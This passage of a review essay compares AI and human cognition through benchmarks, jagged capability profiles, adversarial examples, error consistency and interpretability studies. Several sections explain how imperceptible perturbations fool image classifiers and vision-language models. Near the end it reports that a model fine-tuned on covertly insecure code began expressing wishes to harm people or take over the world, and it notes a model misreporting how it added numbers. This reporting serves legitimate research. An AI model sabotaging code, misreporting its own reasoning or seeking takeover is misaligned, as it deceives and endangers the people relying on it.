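A general factor doesn't settle how to weight different abilities, because its weights come from the data and change with the tests and the models. On Krakauer's five tests, coding had about the same weight as the others. When he added a harder test of general knowledge, only nine models had taken all six tests, and the weight of coding fell by more than half. The choice of weights matters less when the correlations are strong, because most choices then give nearly the same ranking.

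### One factor, but still strange

Suppose three AI models and a person take tests of maths and vision, each marked out of 100:

| | Maths | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 |
| Person | 30 | 95 |

Each model's vision score is half its maths score. Across the models, the correlation between the two scores is 1, a single factor accounts for all the variation, and any weighted average with positive weights ranks the models in the same order. If another model in this series scored 60 for maths, you could confidently predict 30 for vision.

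The same rule predicts that the person will score 15 for vision, but they score 95. Improvement along this line won't make the models humanlike either, because even a model with full marks in maths would score only 50 for vision. The models form a perfect linear scale among themselves, but none has a profile close to the person's.

Maths and vision scores can also be perfectly correlated among people. If we add two more people, one with 10 for maths and 75 for vision and the other with 20 and 85, the correlation among the three people is again 1. Across all six test-takers, however, it is about −0.36. Those who are better at maths tend to be worse at vision in the combined results, although the opposite is true within each group.

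A general factor is found by comparing members of a group with one another, whereas the claim that AI is strange compares AI with people. The 66%, 75% and 90% figures come from analyses that contain no people, so they can't count against that claim. They do count against the idea that AI systems' scores on different tests are unrelated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would do better to drop the premise that abilities correlate weakly. Their argument needs only the more modest premise that correlations in one kind of mind may not hold in another, which Chalmers also warned about in connection with an intelligence explosion. A high IQ score is a sign of other abilities in a person because psychologists have measured those correlations in people, and researchers have to measure them separately in AI.

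Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models that fit a general factor but still differ from people. They adapted three psychological tests: a set of pattern puzzles, a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, and a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. The models took all three tests, and 11 people took the two games. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, so models that did well on the benchmarks generally did well on these tests too.

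But people and models had trouble with different things. In the box game, people scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember where they had looked and 0.98 when they had a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models had the full record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description containing only information already in the picture.

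The researchers also compared which parts of the tests were hard for people and for each model. For eight of the ten models, the two were unrelated, or the parts people found hard were relatively easy for the model. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the best models in the group and matched people about as well as people matched one another. That could mean models become more humanlike as they improve, but two models and 11 people are too few to establish a trend.

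## How uneven are AI abilities compared with human ones?

By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, yet models from several companies could still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Researchers call an AI system "jagged" if it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that people find no harder.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

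The word comes from a field experiment with the Boston Consulting Group, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues released as a working paper in September 2023. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), by Harvard's D3 Institute, the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. One kind of assignment was to devise a new product and plan its launch. The other was a brand strategy case, in which the consultants had to combine spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes.

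On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis.

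Both assignments resembled the consultants' normal work, with no obvious sign of which one GPT-4 would get wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore described the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, where tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 had such a frontier, but a poor measure of its shape, because it tested people using the model rather than the model alone and included only one task beyond the frontier.

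### AI abilities in late 2026

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are much stronger in their best areas. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so AI isn't just good at searching for counterexamples.

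AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work, from a much lower level. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agent fails most of the projects, but no single freelancer would come close to 100% either, because the projects come from many trades.

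Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar game-like environments, rose even faster. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Yet users complain that the same model struggles with a much more basic task, working out what they want. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it has great trouble with this even though it solves extremely hard problems.

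*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models fail at easy tasks. The questions are new ones modelled on embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media. Each original question had to be easy to explain and require no expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, in families of four closely related versions.

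The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop follows from requiring several right answers instead of one. If a model or a person has a 97% chance of getting each of four answers right, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about 89% of the time.

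Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. However, Kelly and colleagues only used original questions that had caused a failure. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, similarly left out questions that models already answered well. Tests built this way can show that models still make absurd mistakes, but they exaggerate how common those mistakes are.

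In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of question about real scenes. On simulated scenes, however, people beat every model that had not been specially trained. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI has also published success rates for the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot with the type of work, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) report:

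| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These rates are uneven but not obviously strange, since an engineer would probably also find it easier to watch a training run than to write code for a complicated system. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise since March.

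### Estimating a capability profile

A benchmark score mixes several abilities, so it doesn't show which one caused a system to fail. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to separate these abilities. They compare the problem to high jumping. You can predict an athlete's next jump better if you know that she can clear two metres than if you know that she cleared 85% of her past attempts at unknown heights.

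To find the heights of the bars, the researchers had two language models rate how much of each capability 19,535 benchmark questions require, on a scale from 0 to 5. A statistical model then estimated each system's capabilities from its right and wrong answers. For each capability a question needs, the statistical model subtracts the question's demand from the system's level. It then combines these margins, giving the lowest extra weight, adds a constant shared by all systems, and converts the result into a probability of success.

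Suppose a question requires language ability at level 1 and planning at level 3, and a system has language ability at level 4 and planning at level 2. The system's margins are +3 and −1, which average +1. The researchers' formula gives about −0.3, so the system's strong language ability doesn't make up for its weak planning.

These are the average results for six systems from Google and OpenAI:

| Capability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
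|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (finding means to an end) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (knowing that unseen things still exist) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

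All six systems were strong and weak in similar areas, and the differences between capabilities were much larger than those between systems. This fits the strong correlations among models. *CogGym* (2026) similarly found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to match people's behaviour well or badly in the same psychology experiments.

The profile looks very jagged, but Prunty and colleagues didn't test any people. They also don't assume that level 3 in planning is as demanding as level 3 in language, so a low number doesn't prove that a system is below human level. The accuracy figures, which don't depend on the statistical model, vary much less. The six systems also included small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, reached 4.25 in planning, while the next best reached 2.37, so a newer model can quickly improve on one of these weak abilities.

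### Why are the abilities uneven?

Training data explains part of this unevenness. The internet contains a huge amount of text about law, history and programming, but people rarely write down what everyone around them can see. A model trained on this text will learn more about contract law than about where the mugs are on a table.

Reinforcement learning adds to the unevenness because it needs a score. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program and score it immediately, so companies can give models an enormous amount of practice at maths and coding. Good judgement about research is much harder to score. But this is a poor explanation of the failures with pictures, because "how many mugs?" has a definite answer, and companies could generate millions of simulated scenes in which they already know the count. If ease of checking matters most, models should soon become reliable at such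 questions once companies decide to train them on similar ones.

AI's lack of a body may also matter. Children learn about objects by handling them, with senses that evolved for the purpose. Prunty and colleagues argue that because AI shares neither our evolution nor our development, we can't assume it has the basic abilities we take for granted in any adult. *FlowBench* limits this explanation, since GPT-6 Astra has never reached for anything but judges distances in real scenes better than people do. A body may still be important for learning to act in the physical world, which none of the tests above measure.

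### The "dark matter" proposal

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, take the training-data explanation furthest. AI models learn from what people write and do, but most of the thinking behind it leaves no record. The researchers use "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape our behaviour but are hard to infer from it, by analogy with the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Their main examples are:

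- metacognition, or monitoring your own thinking
- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the situation changes
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, or jumping from observations to a possibly new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

To illustrate this unevenness, researchers asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to write a web app with three chess positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but often used illegal positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might struggle to code the board, but would at least check that the app let you practise endgames. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept repeating the failed approach after the researchers gave it feedback, even though the app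 already used a chess library that could have checked the positions.

Mineault and colleagues' second piece of evidence concerns long tasks. If a task has *n* steps and a system has probability *p* of getting each one right, it will complete the task with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99, it has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69. The ratio of the first length to the second is about 0.32 for any value of *p*. For models since GPT-4 the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04, so people's success falls off much more gradually as tasks get longer. The researchers suggest that this is because people notice their mistakes and recover from them.

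That may be right, but a mixed group of people would produce the same pattern. If some can do almost any task and others fail at most of them, the group's success rate will fall slowly even if nobody recovers from mistakes. The low ratio also doesn't mean that people do better overall, since by the paper's figures they succeed at about 20% of tasks that take 16 hours, while Anthropic's Mythos succeeds at 50%.

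The researchers also sorted 37 benchmarks that companies used for three models released in late 2025. Nearly all of them tested abilities in which AI had made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. Only two clearly tested abilities in the category that contains most of the dark matter. But that category's official description is "rarely explored", so a low count is to be expected.

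The best test of the proposal would be to supply the missing data. Mineault and colleagues want to record the eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity of people working on tasks that rely on the neglected abilities. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data as a first milestone, before anyone pays for more. A fair experiment would train one copy of a model on these recordings and another on the same amount of ordinary data from the same tasks. If the first copy did better on new tasks that need these abilities, that would strongly support the proposal. If both improved equally, AI would need more examples of those tasks, but not a record of how people think.

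Progress since the proposal appeared counts against parts of it. Mineault and colleagues use the ARC puzzles as an example of poor cognitive flexibility, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3. They could reply that practice on similar games supplied the missing data, which would support their claim about data but weaken the case for recording brains. They also list social reasoning as a weakness, but Prunty and colleagues found social cognition to be one of AI's strengths. That result is uncertain too, because models may have been trained on similar questions.

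The evidence on abductive reasoning is also mixed. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people got 84.6% right on the questions that at least three-quarters of the models answered correctly, but only 48.7% on the questions that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. If the models had no ability to reason abductively, they would be unlikely to struggle with the same questions as people. Still, answering a set question is much easier than coming up with a new scientific theory.

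### Shrinking gaps in a strange order

Good evidence supports the view that jaggedness is temporary. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months. GPT-6 Astra now beats people on *FlowBench*'s questions about real scenes, the kind of everyday visual task that critics often said AI couldn't do. Past predictions that a particular weakness would last have often been wrong.

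AI acquired these abilities in a very different order from humans. A child can count mugs years before learning what a prime number is, whereas AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could count mugs reliably. Even if models stop making such mistakes next year, they will still have learned these things in the opposite order. And as Schneider argues, fixing AI's weaknesses won't remove its exceptional strengths.

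This unevenness is a serious problem for comparisons between AI and students at successive stages of school. AI in late 2026 would rank above almost every mathematician if judged by the hardest thing it can do, but below a schoolchild if judged by the easiest thing it gets wrong. Averaging the two rankings wouldn't give an accurate description of any person's abilities.

Difficulty for AI often matches difficulty for people much more closely within a single kind of task than across different kinds. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) compared how people and models search a picture for a target among distractors. The conditions that slowed people down most also caused the most errors in models, with a correlation of 0.91 across 18 combinations of conditions. The questions on abductive reasoning show a similar but weaker pattern.

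### Would people look just as jagged to an AI?

How uneven a mind's abilities look depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose we ranked tasks by how soon language models could do them. Writing fluently about almost any subject would be an elementary skill, and counting mugs reliably would be an advanced one. A typical person would fail many of the elementary tests and pass some of the advanced ones, so human abilities would look uneven.

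*FlowBench* gives a small real example. It includes questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and about thresholds, such as how many objects are within a certain number of centimetres:

| | Relations | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% |

People were more uneven than the models here. Their accuracy dropped by about 16 points between the two kinds of question, while each model's dropped by about 9. People also did badly when they had to imagine how a movement would change which objects were nearer. When the movement changed the answer, they were right only 54% of the time, and their mistakes were always the answer that had been correct before the movement.

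Some of AI's unevenness also resembles our own. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct scientific ideas as they could produce. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on neuroscience and worse on fundamental physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and worse on nanoscience. Human scientists have specialities too, and we don't find it strange that a neuroscientist knows less physics.

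AI abilities look uneven when measured against human ones, but human abilities look equally uneven when measured against AI ones, so it is misleading to call only AI uneven. The difference still has practical consequences, because people have designed jobs, exams and tools for one another. As Prunty and colleagues point out, employers test applicants for specialist skills and assume that any adult has the basic ones. When 410 employees rated what their work requires, planning was among the most important capabilities for nearly every activity, but it was one of the AI systems' weaker ones.

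## Do AI systems make human mistakes and use human methods?

Uneven abilities don't prove unfamiliar methods, as the weekday calculator showed. Researchers study how strange an AI's methods are by comparing its mistakes with ours or looking inside the network. They have found big differences from human thinking, but also more resemblance than the word "alien" suggests.

### Adversarial examples

Some of the strangest known mistakes come from image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described a way to alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier confidently mislabels it. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. In a famous case from 2015, adding faint noise to a picture of a panda made a classifier label it "gibbon".

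To make an adversarial image, a program works out how each pixel affects the classifier's output. Making one pixel a little redder might very slightly raise the probability of "gibbon". The program shifts every pixel in whichever direction raises that probability, usually within a strict limit. Each shift has little effect, but a picture has so many pixels that together the shifts can change the label. Other classifiers often mislabel the altered picture too, even ones with a different design or different training data.

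Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda example, concluded that classifiers don't learn the concepts behind their labels. They compared classifiers, which work on ordinary pictures but fail on unusual ones, to a "Potemkin village", or false front. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also used adversarial examples to argue that this kind of learning is superficial. The rival explanation is that classifiers use real patterns that people can't see.

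### Learning from mislabelled photos

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the rival explanation with a training set that looks like nonsense to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, including cats, dogs and ships.
2. They picked a new class for each photo, either at random or by a fixed rule that might turn every dog into a "cat".
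3. They altered the photo very slightly, so that the classifier put it in the new class.
4. They relabelled the photo with that class. A photo that any person would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these photos and labels, then tested it on ordinary photos with the correct labels.

They did the same with a second collection, a simplified version of the ImageNet photo set. These are the new classifiers' scores on ordinary photos:

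| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random labels, almost the only thing that connected a photo to its new label was the alteration that people can't see. The new classifier could still recognise real cats, which it couldn't have learned to do from meaningless noise. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also appear in ordinary photos of cats.

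The fixed rule gives even stronger evidence. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would call every dog a cat and get almost all the test photos wrong. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned the hidden patterns, even though the visible shapes predicted its training labels perfectly.

This also helps explain why one adversarial picture can fool many classifiers, since networks that learn from similar photos probably pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned best from the relabelled photos were also the easiest to fool with pictures made for another network.

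Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made some that contain no useful patterns, so a classifier can't learn anything from them. But the main result has held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical research groups later replicated and extended it.

The remaining dispute is whether the hidden patterns are "real". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, that a pattern should count as useful only if it also helps networks that learn in ways other than labeling pictures. The test photos also came from the same collections as the training photos, so a pattern could predict "cat" because of how people took or processed those photos and have little to do with cats.

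So the experiment shows that fooled classifiers are responding to something, but not that they know what a cat is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that these classifiers respond reasonably by "an alien reasoning process". The patterns can fairly be called alien, but "reasoning" is a generous word for picking a label.

### Can people see what a classifier sees?

Experiments from the same period suggest that the patterns aren't completely alien either. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled classifiers and asked the people to guess the machine's label. Many of the pictures looked odd, such as a golden blob that a classifier had labeled a "bagel". When people chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. Even with 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did better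 than chance.

That 88% makes the agreement sound much stronger than it was. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that a person could beat chance by matching the machine on two pictures out of 48. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the 48-label experiments matched it on even half.

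Dujmović and colleagues also ran a version with more tempting alternatives. One picture contained a bright orange curve, which a classifier had confidently labelled "volcano". People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, they agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They had probably been relying on colour and rough shape, which narrowed the options but didn't identify one object.

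These experiments used more visible changes than those made to the panda picture. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, but they thought this might be due to the limits of our eyesight rather than our concepts. Some alterations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor, so nobody could see them on a screen.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people respond slightly to very faint changes in images. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photo, each altered to push classifiers towards a different wrong label, and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people picked the version that the alterations favoured 52% of the time. A neural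 network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. The alterations therefore influence both people and networks, but they influence networks far more.

Those classifiers are now old, but newer systems have the same problem. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested several open vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, and found that changes people can't notice substantially alter how the models describe a picture. The tests didn't include the leading closed models, so they don't show whether those are equally easy to fool.

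### Do people and models get the same things wrong?

Researchers design adversarial examples to fool machines, so these pictures say little about the mistakes AI makes in ordinary use. To study those, researchers often use error consistency, which measures how far two test-takers get the same items wrong. It is usually written κ (kappa):

κ = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

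Suppose a person and a model each label 100 pictures and get 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we'd expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they got the same pictures wrong, and 0 means they agreed as often as we'd expect by chance. "Agreement" here means only that both were right or both were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed.

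Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people on 80 black silhouettes of things such as bears, bicycles and ovens. Some of their results were:

| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 (average for two people) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 0.48 |
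| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's mistakes as well as people matched one another's. Newer models' mistakes weren't always more like people's. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a much lower κ than Opus 4.6. The test used only 80 pictures, so small differences in the table mean little.

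A model that resembles people on one task may not resemble them on another. Athreya and Malladi also asked models which of three objects was the odd one out. Opus 4.6, the most humanlike model on silhouettes, chose the same object as most people only 40% of the time. A model that always chose the object in the same position would have matched them 39% of the time.

A low κ can also reflect high accuracy, because a model that makes hardly any mistakes has few to share with us. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement in earlier research to differences in accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were about equally accurate.

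Some of the difference comes from eyesight. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used distorted pictures that people had seen for a fifth of a second in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. The average κ was 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and a leading open image model. Blurring the pictures before giving them to the model raised its κ with people to 0.37 without any retraining. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, which was also people's accuracy. The best amount of blur removed roughly the same fine detail that human vision loses in such a brief look.

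Blurring also changed which clues the model used. In some pictures, an object had the shape of one thing and the texture of another, like a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 96% of the time. The model chose the shape 60% of the time with sharp pictures and 96% with blurred ones. This supports Zhou and Firestone's suggestion that some apparent differences in thinking are really differences in eyesight. But blur destroys texture, leaving the model little but shape to use, so the result doesn't show that the model recognises shapes the way we do.

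### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied the kinds of mistakes people and models make when inferring the rules of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. They used wrong answers from a study of over 1,700 people and from two open models, one of which they ran at three levels of effort.

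For each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They used a language model to generate small edits to the program and kept the edited versions that produced exactly that wrong answer. This gave them possible mistaken rules for about half of the people's wrong answers and 51–63% of the models'.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. The most common wrong answer fits the rule "colour the rightmost shape red", which works for the first two examples but not the third. People and models both tended to use rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. Their most common mistake was to base the answer on the wrong property, as in this puzzle. The model with adjustable effort used simpler rules at lower effort settings, which suggests that machines, like people, take shortcuts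 when thinking takes a lot of effort.

But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between the models. The second range is probably inflated, because three of the four "models" were the same one at different levels of effort. Still, there is other evidence that models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

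The method of LeGris and colleagues can find only mistakes close to the correct rule, so the unexplained half may include stranger ones. An edited program shows a rule that would produce the answer, not how a person or model reached that answer. To find that out, researchers have to examine what happens inside the person or model.

### How a language model adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 when it answers straight away. They substituted components that are easier to interpret for parts of the network, then followed how these components influenced one another and the answer.

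They found two calculations going on in parallel. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which makes about 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

Children learn at school to add 36 and 59 by starting with the last digits. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude gets the first digit from its estimate of the sum instead of carrying the 1.

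Each half of Claude's method would be familiar to most adults. We know from memory that 6 and 9 make 15, and we estimate totals to check a shopping bill. The strange part is that Claude does both at once and combines a rough total with an exact last digit.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add, but not the method the network had used. The two probably differ because Claude learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but learned to add by whatever method gave the right answers in training.

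*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) also suggests that a model's humanlike explanations can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 recognised AI-generated portraits better than the average young adult did. But the humanlike clues that models cited matched their verdicts better than they matched whether the portraits were actually AI-generated.

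Anthropic's researchers found that their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute components may not capture everything in the real network. A model that writes out its working may also add differently, since it can carry a 1 on the page as a child does.

### A humanlike shortcut

Everyday reasoning provides a better case for a shared method. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about ordinary events. In one, a bowl of soup is on a table and someone turns on the stove. The soup will get colder, because it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often say it will get warmer.

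Details that shouldn't matter affected people and models in similar ways. Both did better on compass directions when the problem mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby painting. A version of Google's Gemma 4 matched people best, and its correlation with human accuracy across 22 types of problem was 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, compared with an average of 71% for people, but resembled people less.

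Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' artificial neurons. Some responded mainly to a problem's particular content, such as soup or a stove, and others to its abstract structure. The researchers disturbed each kind and found that the content neurons were disproportionately responsible for the models' humanlike answers. The models resembled people because they matched familiar patterns rather than applying an abstract rule.

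The researchers argue that people do the same. This is plausible, since people also find a logic problem easier or harder depending on what it is about. But the researchers couldn't disturb people's neurons in the same way, so they showed the mechanism only in the models. The models also learned from text by people who make these mistakes, so they may have picked up the mistakes without the human process behind them.

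### Are adversarial examples like optical illusions?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare adversarial examples to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a machine because of one absurd mistake. Many adversarial images also work on several networks, just as most illusions work on nearly everyone.

But people can often find out that an illusion is false. If two equal lines look unequal, we can measure them. A simple classifier has no second source of information to check its label against. This difference matters less for current AI, because a chatbot that can run programs could also measure the lines in a picture.

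Zhou and Firestone prefer to compare adversarial pictures to a cloud that looks like a dog. People can say that the cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, so it can't output "an orange curve that looks a bit like a volcano." Some bizarre answers may therefore come from the way researchers pose the question. This explanation works well for blobs and curves but not for the panda mislabeled as a gibbon, which looks nothing like a gibbon to us.

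Neither comparison shows that machines work as we do. An octopus could have its own optical illusions and still see very differently from us. Even shared mistakes are weak evidence of a shared method, because two students can fail the same exam question for different reasons. Different mistakes don't prove that the methods differ either, as the blurring experiment showed.

Experiments that change something and measure the effect are better evidence, and so far their results vary by task. Classifiers rely heavily on patterns that barely affect us, which is a real difference in method. In everyday reasoning, some models seem to use a shortcut that people probably use too. So it makes little sense to call a system's methods familiar or strange without naming the task.

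## Will AI minds become more like ours or less?

Future AI will probably become more like us in some ways and less in others. A chatbot's personality could stay humanlike because customers prefer it, while its methods of proving theorems become harder for mathematicians to follow. Past trends are mixed. The two best models in one set of psychological tests also matched people most closely, but on black silhouettes, some newer models' mistakes were less humanlike than those of older models. So forecasts depend mostly on arguments about what training does to a model.

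### A character learned from human writing

Language models learn from what people write, which is a good reason to expect them to be familiar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea into a theory of how AI assistants behave.

The theory holds that a model learns to represent many characters, or "personas", by learning to predict text, and that later training selects the helpful assistant from among them. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that David wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes.

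According to Marks and colleagues, each example in this later training acts as evidence about the assistant's character, and training makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give the reply in the example.

This explains why a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages your program is probably malicious in other ways. The same training did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, since a person who does what you ask is just being helpful.

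There is also evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after harmful training of this kind. They could make the model behave worse by turning the pattern up, or better by turning it down. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned. In another study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of the features (identifiable patterns of activity) were specific to the version of the model that had undergone later training.

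The theory is hard to refute, however. Models have made mistakes that few educated people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the underlying network. Similarly, a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C might give that false belief to a scientist in the story. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means strange mistakes hardly ever count against the theory, even though humanlike behaviour counts for it.

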